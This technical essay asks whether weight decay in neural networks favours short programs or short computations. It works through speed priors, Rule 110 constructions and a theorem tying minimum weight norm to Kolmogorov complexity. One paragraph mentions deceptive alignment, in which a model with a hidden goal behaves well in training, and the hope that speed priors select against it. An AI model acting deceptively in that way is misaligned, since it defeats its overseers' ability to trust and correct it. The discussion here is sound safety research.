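# Does the size of a neural network's weights measure how long it computes, or only what it stores?

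## Weight norm, serial computation and speed priors

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding numbers, some of which, the weights, stay the same from one input to the next. Training starts with random weights and gradually changes them to lower the loss, a score of how badly the network does on its training examples. Training nearly always pushes the weights towards zero as well, usually through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) treat weight decay as a key setting in the pretraining of language models, and find that stronger weight decay makes a model gain more from later training. Among networks that fit the data about equally well, weight decay makes training favour those with small weights.

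A penalty on weights may also favor short computations, but only indirectly. The penalty depends only on the stored numbers, so anyone can calculate it without running the network or counting the steps it takes on an input. But a longer computation may need more weights, or larger ones, which would increase the penalty.

### The price of a network

Write θ for the whole list of weights, θ₁ to θₙ. The weight norm, in the sense that matters most here, is the sum of their squares:

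‖θ‖² = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

The norm is strictly the square root of this, but both rank networks in the same order. Some authors replace the square with another power p. In every version, a weight of zero adds nothing.

One update with weight decay turns θ into (1 − λ)θ − α∇f(θ), where ∇f is the gradient of the loss, α the learning rate and λ a small number such as 0.001. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) restate the well-known fact that, under plain stochastic gradient descent, this rule takes exactly the same steps as training without decay on the loss plus (λ/2α)‖θ‖². The equivalence fails under Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients are penalized less.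 Loshchilov and Hutter propose AdamW, which shrinks all weights separately from the gradient step and at the same rate, and they show that no penalty on the plain squared norm reproduces it. In a simplified case where Adam's scaling factors stay constant, AdamW is equivalent to penalizing a sum of squared weights in which each square is multiplied by its own factor. For networks trained with AdamW, the weight norm is therefore only an approximation to what decay favours, and none of these corrections adds a term for running time.

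A small norm is no evidence of a simple function or a short computation when the weights feed into a normalization layer, which rescales the signal inside a network to a standard size. Halving all of these weights cuts their contribution to the squared norm to a quarter, but the layer undoes the change and the function stays the same. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, prove that the curvature of the loss with respect to these weights grows as the inverse square of their scale, so halving them multiplies it by four. When the curvature passes a threshold that depends on the learning rate, training becomes unstable and the loss jumps. The researchers saw more of these jumps under stronger weight decay in a Transformer with 187 million parameters and in an image classifier. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the jumps appeared only with normalization.

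With those qualifications the norm can serve as a price. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and they differ in cost. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and suppose the function wanted is "multiply by four". Weights of 4 and 1 do it at a cost of 16 + 1 = 17. Weights of 2 and 2 do it at a cost of 8, and no other pair is cheaper. So 8 is the price of this function in this architecture. In general, the cheapest network that computes a function f has the cost

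N(f) = min { ‖θ‖² : the network with weights θ computes f }.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) uses a minimum of this form, taken over networks of every size in one family. Theorems on the subject are about N(f), but training yields a single network, which gradient descent reached from one starting point with limited compute. That network may not have the smallest weight norm among those that compute the same function. Musat states that the main results concern only the global optimum, not the dynamics of training. A theorem about N(f) shows what a weight penalty would select if training could search every network, but experiments are needed to find out what training does select.

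### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A computation can be "long" in several senses. The *description length* of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. *Running time* is the number of steps a program takes before it stops. Two other measures apply to circuits, which are fixed wirings of elementary operations without loops. *Circuit size* is the total number of operations, whether they run in parallel or in sequence. *Circuit depth* is the length of the longest chain of serial steps, which are operations that must wait for the result of an earlier one.

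Consider the multiplication of two whole numbers below 1,000. One can store every product in a table, or multiply digit by digit as children learn to do at school, or add the first number to a running total as many times as the second number demands. Very roughly, the costs are these:

| Method | Length when written out | Running time | Circuit size | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | about 6 million digits | one look-up | about a million two-way selections | about 20 selections |
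| School method | a short text | nine one-digit products, then the additions | the same operations | one product, then the chain of additions |
| Repeated addition | a very short text | up to 999 additions | 999 additions | 999 additions |

The circuit for the table is huge but shallow. It has to narrow a million entries down to one, and if it halves the candidates at each stage, it needs about 20 stages, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Repeated addition is a tiny program with a long serial chain, because each addition needs the previous total. Its circuit must also contain the wiring for the largest case, even when the input is 3 × 2. If the numbers run up to a million, the table grows to a trillion entries and repeated addition takes up to 999,999 steps, but the text of the repeated-addition program does not change.

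All three methods in the table compute the same function, so they share one description length, and it is small. The six million digits are the length of one wasteful program for that function. The online notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* makes the same point with strings of symbols. Any string has a program that prints it by quoting it in full, so its description length is never much more than its own length. But a program can print a string of n zeros with a loop, which takes only a fixed piece of text plus about log n symbols to write down n.

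Confusion between these quantities has led to disagreement. In the essay *Musings on the Speed Prior*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses "speed" for several measures, including mixtures of circuit size and circuit depth, and mixtures of description length and running time, where running time is either the maximum or the average over inputs. One of his arguments against selecting for speed starts from double descent, the finding that as networks grow, their performance on new data first improves, then worsens around the size at which they can only just fit the training data, and then improves again. If small models are fast, selecting the fastest model that fits the data would pick one around the size where performance worsens. A reader objected that those experiments vary the width of the network, and that networks of equal depth take about equally long to run. Hubinger similarly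 concedes that his argument holds for total computation but does not seem to hold for depth.

Circuit size is the hardest of the four to classify. It counts work done, which sounds like time, but Hubinger points out that the number of gates is also a kind of description length, because writing a circuit down means listing every gate. The same reader found it odd to class circuit size as a speed measure at all. That objection seems fair for serial time, since the multiplication table is a very large circuit with very little depth.

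### Where a network gets its serial steps

Most operations within one layer of a network run in parallel. Serial steps come from elsewhere, and there are three possible sources.

The most obvious source of serial computation is the stack of layers, since each layer needs the output of the one below. In an untied network, every layer has its own weights, and the designer sets the number of layers before training. The network therefore takes the same number of serial steps on every input, easy or hard. Adding serial steps means adding layers, and each new layer has its own weights, which add terms to the norm.

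A looped network applies one block of weights repeatedly. In the version that Musat analyses, each pass of a Transformer block updates a working memory and extends it by one position, and the run ends when a designated neuron's value turns positive. The number of weights depends on the layer widths, the alphabet size and the number of attention heads, but not on the number of passes, so the same weights can run for ten passes on one input and ten million on another. Given unbounded memory, looping also makes a network Turing complete, meaning that it can in principle run any program, unlike a network of fixed depth.

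The third source is the text a language model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought. The model reads each token back in and runs all its layers again with the same weights. Musat classes this as another form of looping, except that the network must turn its internal state into symbols from a fixed alphabet between passes. An ordinary language model can therefore be both untied and looped, because its layers have different weights from one another but the model reuses them all for each new token. How its weight norm relates to its computation is then two questions, one about the computation within a single pass and one about the computation across passes.

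An outside observer also can't always tell an untied network from a looped one. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) studies image models whose separate layers may behave like a few blocks applied repeatedly. If repeating those blocks reproduces the layers exactly, a short program with a loop can replace the untied stack.

### Priors that do charge for time

A prior is a preference among solutions before considering how well they fit the data. A simplicity prior gives more weight to solutions with shorter descriptions. In its classic form, due to Ray Solomonoff, a program of |p| bits gets a prior weight of 2 to the power −|p|, so each additional bit halves the weight, but running time has no effect on it. A speed prior gives more weight to solutions that need less computation.

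Leonid Levin supplied the measure from which most speed priors descend. The Levin cost of a string x is

Kt(x) = min over programs p of { |p| + log₂ t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to produce x. Why the logarithm? *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) offers a picture that helps, of a monkey at a keyboard who must first type out a time limit and then the program. Writing down a limit of t steps takes about log₂ t bits, so time and program length come out in the same currency.

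Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this measure into a probability distribution, first in the 2000 report *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* and then in a separate 2002 paper. He postulated that the total probability of everything that cannot be computed within time t, even by the most efficient method, should be inversely proportional to t. He named the distribution that satisfies this postulate the Speed Prior. To sample from it, an algorithm tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that took i tosses, allows 2ⁱ steps of computation. It then runs a program whose bits are further coin tosses, halving the remaining allowance whenever the program reads another bit.

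The recipe charges for program length twice, once because the right bits must come up and once because every bit halves the time left. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, make this exact. Up to a constant factor, a program's weight in Schmidhuber's prior is 2 to the power −2|p|, divided by its running time. They propose a variant that charges for length once:

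S(x) = sum over programs p that output x of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

The variant still favors strings that can be computed quickly, as the name "speed prior" suggests. The strings that no program can compute within t steps have a combined weight of at most 1/t. A predictor based on the variant makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that some program can generate in polynomial time. Computing the variant exactly is impractical, however. Filan and colleagues give an algorithm that takes doubly exponential time and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

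The logarithm keeps the penalty for running time small. Since log₂ of 1,000 is about 10 and log₂ of 1,000,000 is about 20, running for a million steps instead of a thousand adds about 10 bits, little more than it takes to store one typed character. A billionfold slowdown adds about 30 bits. In Schmidhuber's version, where length counts double, being 5 bits shorter offsets a thousandfold slowdown. If the penalty were the running time itself instead of its logarithm, going from a thousand steps to a million would add 999,000.

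In the multiplication example, the stored table saves at most about 10 bits of time over repeated addition but adds roughly 20 million bits of length, so it does far worse under Levin's cost. It does better only if time is nearly all that counts, which is the case Hubinger has in mind when he warns that a strong enough push for speed ends in a look-up table. A 10-bit difference could still decide between close competitors, because it makes one program a thousand times less probable than another of the same length.

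*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies Levin's measure to language models. It counts running time in thinking tokens and adds the logarithm of that count to a description length, so a long chain of thought is explicitly penalized. The weight norm has no term for running time. Musat proves that the minimum weight norm of looped networks follows program length. Running time can affect that minimum only through the weights that the longer computation needs.

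This question matters for deceptive alignment, in which a model with an unintended goal behaves well in training because it has reasoned that doing so serves that goal. Some researchers hope that a speed prior would select against such a model because the extra reasoning takes time. But ordinary training penalises large weights rather than computation time, so it would have the same effect only if the extra reasoning also required larger weights.

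## A worked example: the same long computation in different architectures

Whether a longer computation needs more weights depends on the network's architecture, and one example is small enough to work out by hand. The computation has to be easy to write down but hard to shorten, because otherwise a network could reach the same answer in fewer steps. The cellular automaton Rule 110 meets both conditions. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update at once, each according to its own state and its neighbours' states.

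### Rule 110

Rule 110 acts on a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A 0 becomes a 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. Starting from a single 1 with 0s everywhere else, five adjacent cells go through the states 00001, 00011, 00111, 01101 and 11111.

Matthew Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) that Rule 110 is Turing complete, meaning it can carry out any computation. The program goes into the starting row, and the rule never changes. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives an explicit recipe for turning any Turing machine and its tape into a central pattern of bits with a repeating pattern on either side. The sequence 01101001101000 later appears in the row if and only if the machine halts.

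Universality alone does not show that the steps are hard to skip. Cook's original simulation seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulated, so a shortcut might have removed only those extra steps. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, found a simulation with only a polynomial slowdown and concluded that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. That is, a computer can make the prediction in polynomial time, and every other problem solvable in polynomial time can be translated into such a prediction. A method for jumping far ahead by doing many operations in parallel would therefore speed up all of those problems too. No general shortcut is known, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved it.

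Any real network has a finite row to work on, but that isn't much of a restriction, because a cell's state after T steps depends only on the 2T + 1 cells centered on it at the start. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) also reports P-completeness for small machines that simulate Rule 110, even with bounded starting conditions.

The hardness result is about arbitrary starting rows, and particular rows can still be easy. For example, Cook's proof uses a background that repeats the 14 cells 00010011011111 forever. Each step moves this pattern four cells to the left, so it is back in place after seven steps, and after a million steps it looks the same as after one.

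### One step as a layer

Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Cellular automata, many-valued logic, and deep neural networks*, build the rules of cellular automata out of ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "x and y". Similarly, ReLU(x + y + z − 2) computes "x and y and z". The expression x + y − ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x or y", because the last term subtracts the extra 1 when both are 1.

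Write l, c and r for the left, centre and right cells. Under Rule 110 the centre cell's next state is 1 if c or r is 1, unless all three are 1. In ReLU terms that is

next state = c + r − ReLU(c + r − 1) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2).

There are only eight cases to check:

| l c r | c + r | ReLU(c + r − 1) | ReLU(l + c + r − 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
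| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column, read downwards, is 01101110, which is 110 in binary and gives the rule its name.

To turn the formula into a layer, suppose first that the network has residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input. Musat uses them in the looped case, and Jacot (2026) uses them in the untied case in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*. With these connections, the old value c carries over, and the layer only has to add r and subtract the two ReLU terms. Since r is never negative, it equals ReLU(r), so the layer needs three units, one for r and one for each of the two ReLU terms.

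The layer is a convolution, so it applies the same three units, with the same weights, to every cell. The length of the row therefore does not affect the norm. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that networks of this general kind, applied repeatedly, can represent any cellular automaton.

Each unit has input weights, an output weight and, in two cases, a bias, which is a constant added inside the ReLU. If the biases count as weights, the squares add up to 14:

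| Unit | Input weights and bias | Output weight | Sum of squares | Lowest cost after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(r) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(c + r − 1) | 1, 1, −1 | −1 | 4 | 2√3 ≈ 3.46 |
| ReLU(l + c + r − 2) | 1, 1, 1, −2 | −1 | 8 | 2√7 ≈ 5.29 |
| Whole step | | | 14 | about 10.76 |

### Why a unit costs 2ab

The last column of that table comes from a property of ReLU. Doubling a unit's input weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its output weight then cancels the change. The function stays the same, but the sum of squares changes.

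Let a be the norm of a unit's input weights, bias included, and b the norm of its output weights. Multiplying the inputs by a positive number α and dividing the outputs by α gives the cost

(αa)² + (b/α)² = (αa − b/α)² + 2ab.

The squared term on the right can't be negative, so no choice of α brings the cost below 2ab, and the cost equals 2ab when the two norms match. In the unit for "l and c and r", a is √7 and b is 1. Scaling the input weights from 1 to about 0.61, the bias from −2 to about −1.23, and the output weight from −1 to about −1.63 lowers the unit's cost from 8 to 5.29.

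Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PathProx*, prove that this balance between input and output norms holds for every ReLU unit in any network with the smallest possible sum of squares. This includes convolutional networks, where a whole channel counts as one unit. Yang and colleagues leave out the bias for simplicity, while *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (2024) counts it with the input weights, as the table does. Some training set-ups don't penalise biases. The balance still holds in that case, according to *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023), and the step's sum of squares is 2 + 2√2 + 2√3, or about 8.29. Musat allows only weights that are multiples of a fixed number, which can rule out exact balancing. With whole-number weights, the sum of squares for these three units is 14.

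The product 2ab also explains why the norm can work as a count of circuitry. A unit with half the effect on the output adds half as much to the norm. Replacing one unit with two copies of half the strength therefore leaves the norm unchanged, although it would lower the norm if each unit's contribution grew with the square of its strength. The norm is in effect the number of units, weighted by strength.

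### From ten steps to a million

A looped network applies the same three units T times, so the size of its weights is 10.76 whatever T is. An untied network with residual connections needs three new units for each step, so its weights have size 10.76 T.

Without residual connections, the old value of c is lost unless the layer passes it on. A fourth unit, ReLU(c), can do that, which increases the size of the weights needed for a step by 2, to 12.76.

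| Network | T = 10 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | 10.76 | 10.76 | 10.76 |
| Untied, with residual connections | 107.6 | 10,756 | about 10.76 million |
| Untied, without residual connections | 127.6 | 12,756 | about 12.76 million |

These figures leave out the weights that read the starting row, print the result and stop the loop. If the input includes T, a looped network can count down with a fixed set of weights. If the weights must store T instead, the extra storage grows at most in proportion to the number of digits in T.

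Part of the norm in the bottom row comes from weights that only copy values from one layer to the next. Zhang and Bölcskei point out that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so anyone can append layers of this kind to a network without changing what it computes. Each one adds 4 to the norm for every value it passes on, or 2 if the value is never negative. Depth by itself therefore increases the norm of a network without residual connections, in proportion to how many values have to be carried from layer to layer. With residual connections, a layer that changes nothing can have all its weights at zero.

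That figure depends on how the units are connected. A single unit ReLU(c + r) can carry c and r together and contributes 2√2, which lowers the figure for a step from 12.76 to 11.58. The figures also assume that each step has separate sets of weights for reading and writing the row. As Yang and colleagues note, in a plain stack of ReLU layers the output weights of one layer are the input weights of the next. Most weights then belong to two units, so adding up 2ab over all units would count them twice.

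The same comparison exists for the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which a cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, build a small network that performs one step with 23 weights and biases. Feeding its output back in to run n steps still takes 23, while chaining n separate copies takes 23n. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) gives almost the same count for stacked copies, with 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights. These figures are weight counts, not norms, but using n identical copies multiplies both by n.

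Neither count predicts whether training will find a correct network. Bibin and Dereventsov successfully trained both the looped and the chained version to compute one and two steps. For three or more steps, training failed with all the starting weights, optimizers and settings they tried, although a correct network of exactly that size exists. They deliberately allowed no spare units, so larger networks might do better.

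### Writing the steps out as text

A language model that generates text token by token is like the looped network because it reuses the same weights for every token. Suppose it writes out the history of a Rule 110 row with 100 cells, row by row, with one token per cell. To produce each token, it looks up three tokens about 100 places back and applies the rule. A million steps take 100 million tokens, but the weight norm is the same as for ten steps.

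The model has to turn its internal state into symbols between passes, which is not a problem here because the state of a cell is already a single symbol. For a computation with a richer internal state, the model would need extra weights to encode and decode it, and those weights would also be the same for every token.

With enough layers, the model could also compute ten steps of the automaton inside each pass before writing a row, and so write a tenth as many tokens. But if its layers are untied, those ten steps need ten sets of units, and the weight penalty is 107.6 instead of 10.76. In this example weight decay would favour the model that writes out every step, which has the longest chain of thought.

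### Units side by side and units in sequence

The sum of squared weights does not measure serial time, even though it grows in proportion to the number of serial steps in the table's untied entries. Ten copies of the three units, each with its own weights, can advance one row by ten steps if they are arranged in sequence, or ten different rows by one step each if they are arranged side by side in a single layer. The sum is 107.6 in both arrangements because it does not depend on where each weight is in the network, but the circuit depth of the sequence is ten times greater.

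So the untied norm grows with circuit size. Serial steps raise it only because they need units, and parallel steps raise it just as much. Jacot's theorem for untied residual networks also concerns the number of nodes in a circuit. One of the theorem's size measures even favours circuits with a few wide layers over long narrow ones, but that measure is not the plain sum of squares.

Weight sharing complicates this, and convolutions share weights just as loops do. On a row of 100 cells, ten steps of Rule 110 are 1,000 cell updates. A looped convolution that performs all of them has a norm of 10.76. A stack of ten convolutions has a norm of 107.6, since it shares weights across cells but not across steps. If every cell had its own weights at every step, the norm would be about 10,756. All three networks perform the same updates and have the same longest chain of serial steps. The norm measures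 the number of units the network stores, which equals circuit size only when no two operations use the same weights.

### Cheaper constructions

Each size given so far is for a network built in a particular way, so it is only an upper limit on N(f), the smallest size of any network that computes f.

For Rule 110 it is easy to do better than 10.76. The rule as stated at the start, with one condition for turning 0s into 1s and another for turning 1s into 0s, translates directly into

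next state = c + ReLU(r − c) − ReLU(l + c + r − 2).

The term ReLU(r − c) is 1 only when the centre cell is 0 and its right neighbour is 1. This version needs two units instead of three, and its squared weights sum to 2√2 + 2√7, or about 8.12, per step. A deep network can reduce this sum further by storing a live cell as 0.1 instead of 1. The input weights must then be ten times larger and the output weights ten times smaller, so the bias makes up less of the total, which falls to about 6.32 per step. Converting the result back at the end takes one weight of 10, which adds 100 to the network's total, but this encoding saves far more than that over a thousand steps.

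These savings reduce the weight size needed per step, but the untied network's total still grows in proportion to T. To change that, a network would need to skip steps. P-completeness leaves some room for this, because a wider layer can compute two steps at once from five neighbouring cells. Taken to the extreme, this becomes a look-up table. The state of a cell after ten steps depends on 21 cells, which have 2,097,152 possible patterns. A single-layer table needs a unit for each pattern that leads to a 1. Each unit has at least 21 input weights of magnitude 1 or more, so it adds at least 2√21, or about 9.2, to the total weight size. A dozen of these units add more than the ten steps they are meant to replace.

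Some long computations can be collapsed into a single layer, though. One example is repeating a fixed shuffle of 52 cards 100 times. Each shuffle is a permutation, which a layer without ReLU can perform with 52 weights of 1, one for each card, and zeros elsewhere. A hundred such layers have weights totaling 5,200. But the overall result is also a permutation, so a single layer can produce it with weights totaling 52. Counting shuffles would therefore overestimate the total weight needed by a factor of 100. For a perfect riffle shuffle that leaves the top card on top, eight shuffles restore the deck, so 100 have the same result as four.

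Whether weight decay would favour the short version again depends on the architecture. A looped network has a squared weight norm of 52 whether it performs the original shuffle 100 times or the combined shuffle once, so weight decay doesn't favour the faster one. If an untied network must have exactly 100 layers and has no residual connections, the shortcut doesn't lower the squared norm either, because each of the other 99 layers still has to carry all 52 cards. With residual connections, the weights in those 99 layers can drop to zero. The layer that performs the combined shuffle then has a squared norm of at most 104, since it has to erase each card from its old place as well as write it into the new one.

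A single shuffle can replace a series of shuffles because two in a row make another shuffle that is no harder to write down. Two steps of Rule 110 make a rule that depends on five cells, three steps make one that depends on seven, and nobody knows a compact formula for the result after T steps. As long as no such formula is known, the weight counts in the table for untied layers grow with T, though they could be reduced by using fewer weights per step or having each layer do a few steps at once.

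## Theorems for networks that reuse their weights

A looped network can run Rule 110, one very simple program, for ten steps or a million with the same weight norm. Musat's theorem applies to every program and relates the smallest possible norm of a looped network to description length.

### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns Transformers that apply one block in a loop. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed number δ, such as 1/4, and no larger than a fixed maximum. A weight can therefore take only a limited number of values, much like a weight stored in a few bits on real hardware. The block can be as wide as necessary.

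For any power p of at least 1, add up |θᵢ|^p over all the weights. With p = 2 this is the usual sum of squares. Then divide by δ^p, so that a weight of the smallest non-zero size, δ or −δ, counts as 1. If N(f) now stands for the lowest such total of any looped network that computes f, then

N(f) ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is the description length of f, and ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The same formula holds for a fixed string that a network produces without any input.

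The logarithm comes from the way weights store information. A weight's value carries only a few bits because there are few values to choose from, but its position can carry more. If a non-zero weight could be in any of a thousand places, its position carries about ten bits.

### Turning weights into a program

One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm computes a function with a short description. Suppose the network's total is N. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1, so at most N weights are non-zero. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero does nothing, and deleting all such neurons leaves at most about N neurons. Each weight matrix then has at most about N rows and N columns.

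A program can now list the whole network. For each row, it records the number of non-zero weights. For each of those weights, it gives the value and the column, and the column takes log₂ N bits. The columns take N log₂ N bits altogether, while the row counts and values add at most a constant number of bits per unit of N. The program also needs a routine that runs a network from such a list, but one routine works for all networks. So, for some constant C,

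K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + C·N.

Solving this for N shows that no network for f can have a total much below K(f)/log₂ K(f). The number of passes doesn't affect the length of the list, because the routine repeats the block until the network stops.

### Storing a program in the pattern of weights

The other half starts from a program of n bits and builds a network whose total is close to n/log₂ n. Musat stores the program in a b × b grid of weights, where exactly k weights equal δ and the rest are zero. The positions of the non-zero weights encode the program. For example, a 10 × 10 grid with five non-zero weights has about 75 million possible patterns, enough to store 26 bits, or more than five bits per non-zero weight. In a larger and sparser grid, each non-zero weight stores more bits.

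The network reads one entry of the grid per pass. Some neurons mark the current row and others the current column. For each row i, a unit computes

ReLU(entry of row i in the current column + δ if row i is current − δ).

If row i is not the current row, the sum and the output are both at most zero. If row i is the current row, the last two terms cancel and the output equals the entry. The network then moves on to the next entry. The parts that do this reading need about 11b weights, and their share of the total shrinks towards zero as n grows.

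The network writes each entry into its context, the growing working memory. After the last entry, another part of the network simulates a fixed universal Turing machine, which decodes the pattern and runs the resulting program on the input. The context serves as the machine's tape. One attention head reads the symbol to the left of each cell, another reads the symbol to the right, and a third sends the machine's current state to every cell. This simulator has the same weights for every program, so only the stored pattern grows with n.

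For a million-bit program, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two sides of the formula converge very slowly. The grid suggested by Musat's proof has about 2,500 rows for this program and takes about 375,000 non-zero weights to fill. A grid with about 4,200 rows would need fewer weights. If δ is 1, it needs about 115,000 for the pattern and 46,000 for the reading parts. The total of about 161,000 is still more than three times the formula's figure.

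### What follows for running time

K(f) does not depend on how long the program for f runs, so to leading order N(f) doesn't either. Musat leaves networks with time constraints to future work, and the claims below about running time are deductions from the theorem and its proof.

Musat's simulator can also run any particular Turing machine directly. It needs at most 20 weights of size 1 for each pair of state and tape symbol, plus a few for each state and each symbol. A machine with 50 states and 20 symbols therefore needs at most about 21,000 weights, whether it halts after ten steps or after 10¹⁰⁰.

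Chess on an n × n board shows that a short program can take a very long time to run. The Chess Variant Pages' *Complexity of Large Variants* cites a proof by Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein that this generalised game is EXPTIME-complete, so any method of perfect play must take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. This rules out a shortcut, which is only conjectured to be impossible for Rule 110. The program for perfect play is short because it needs only the rules and a procedure that works backwards from finished games through all possible positions. An ordinary board has at most 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements of pieces. A looped network can run this program on boards of every size with the same weights.

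Levin's measure would hardly penalize this program either, since 2 × 10⁷¹ steps add only about 240 bits, or 30 typed characters. But the penalty keeps growing for larger boards.

Fraenkel also compares chess with nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. Nim can have more possible moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. Both games have short programs that play perfectly, so the minimum norm is small for both, although the nim program finishes quickly and the chess program takes exponential time.

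More generally, a looped network's norm gives no usable upper limit on its running time. These networks can run any program, so the longest finite run among networks with norm at most N grows faster than any computable function of N.

### When the slower solution has the smaller norm

A weight penalty can also favour the slower of two networks that compute the same function, because calculating a table of answers can take fewer weights than storing it.

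Suppose a network has to decide whether a number below one million is prime. A fast network could store a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights, using the number's first three digits to select the row and the last three to select the column. Each of the 78,498 primes below a million would have a non-zero weight in the grid. Finding and reading the right entry takes roughly 13,000 more weights, so the total is about 92,000, and the network answers after a few passes.

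A slow network could write the number out as a row of marks and try every possible divisor. A Turing machine with 50 states and 20 symbols should be more than enough for this, so the network needs at most about 21,000 weights. For numbers close to a million it would run for more than a trillion passes. If δ is 1, the slow network's norm is still less than a quarter of the fast network's. For numbers up to a trillion, the table would need nearly 38 billion weights, while the slow network would still need at most about 21,000. The table is the smaller option only for short ranges, such as the numbers below 100, where storing the 25 primes probably takes fewer weights than any division routine.

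Musat's construction makes a similar trade when it stores a program. Spreading the bits over a mostly empty grid saves weights, but the network has to read the empty entries too. The grid with 2,500 rows has over six million entries, so the network makes over six million passes before it starts running the million-bit program, and it repeats them for every new input.

Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth concerns how much longer it can take to compute a string from a shorter description. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2013) defines the depth of a string at significance b as the shortest running time among programs that print the string and can themselves be compressed by at most b bits. The limit on compression rules out programs that are fast only because they store things they could have calculated. A string of a million zeros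 is shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program just stores and prints it. A string is deep if it has a short program but every program close to the shortest takes a long time to run.

One example of a deep string is a list that records, with one bit per program, whether each of the 1,048,576 programs of exactly 20 bits in some programming language ever halts. Storing the list takes about a million bits, but a program can reconstruct it from the number of programs that halt, which takes only about 20 bits to write down. It runs all the 20-bit programs in parallel until that many have halted, then marks the rest as never halting. As the length of the programs in the list increases, the time this takes grows faster than any computable function.

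The theorem for strings implies that, for long enough lists of this kind, the network with the smallest norm is almost as compact as this slow program. The first half of the proof turns any network with close to the minimum norm into a program with close to the minimum length, so such a network can't produce the string in much less time than its logical depth. "Close" here means within a small percentage, which is looser than within a fixed number of bits b. A network that stored the list would skip the long computation, but its norm would be far larger.

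### From the best network to trained networks

Musat also connects the theorem to training with a weight penalty. Suppose that the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the training data once f is known, and that training minimises

loss + λ·N(f).

If the penalty λ for each unit of N is about the number of bits a weight can store, then λ·N(f) is close to K(f). For data whose best description is a million bits long, that number is about 20. The solution then compresses the data almost as well as the most probable function under Solomonoff's simplicity prior. The match is exact only in the limit of infinitely complex tasks. Choosing λ requires just a rough estimate of the length of the best description. A perfect optimiser with this penalty would therefore act like a simplicity prior with no preference for speed.

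Gradient descent may miss that solution, especially if the shortest program has to run for a million passes before it produces anything useful. The theorem also assumes that the network has unlimited memory because its context can keep growing, while an ordinary language model has a limited context window. It assumes hard-max attention too, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, or the average of several if they tie. Ordinary softmax attention spreads over all positions and may need large weights to imitate hard-max attention.

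The weights must also have fixed precision. If they could have unlimited digits, a single weight could hold a whole program, and the number of non-zero weights would no longer measure how much information a network stores.

Because the equality holds only as K(f) grows, it gives no exact value for any particular function. For chess or testing primes, the direct construction gives only an upper limit. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using language models extensively to construct proofs and write the appendices, with every idea and construction checked by hand. The central argument is a fairly simple count of patterns and addresses, so it is easier to verify than most results of this kind.

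### Random weights do not give the same preference

Musat investigates whether the theorem extends from the best looped network to typical ones, and gets a negative result. This matters because if most random settings of the weights that fit the data corresponded to short programs, training might find a short program without having to find the best one.

The test draws every weight independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network produces no output. A network produces output only if some neuron has both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. When a few non-zero weights are scattered over an ever larger network, the chance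 that any neuron has both falls to zero.

A prior that makes functions exponentially less likely as N(f) increases doesn't work either, because the probabilities add up to infinity. Roughly 2^k functions have descriptions of about k bits, but their N is only about k/log₂ k, so the penalty grows too slowly to offset the number of functions.

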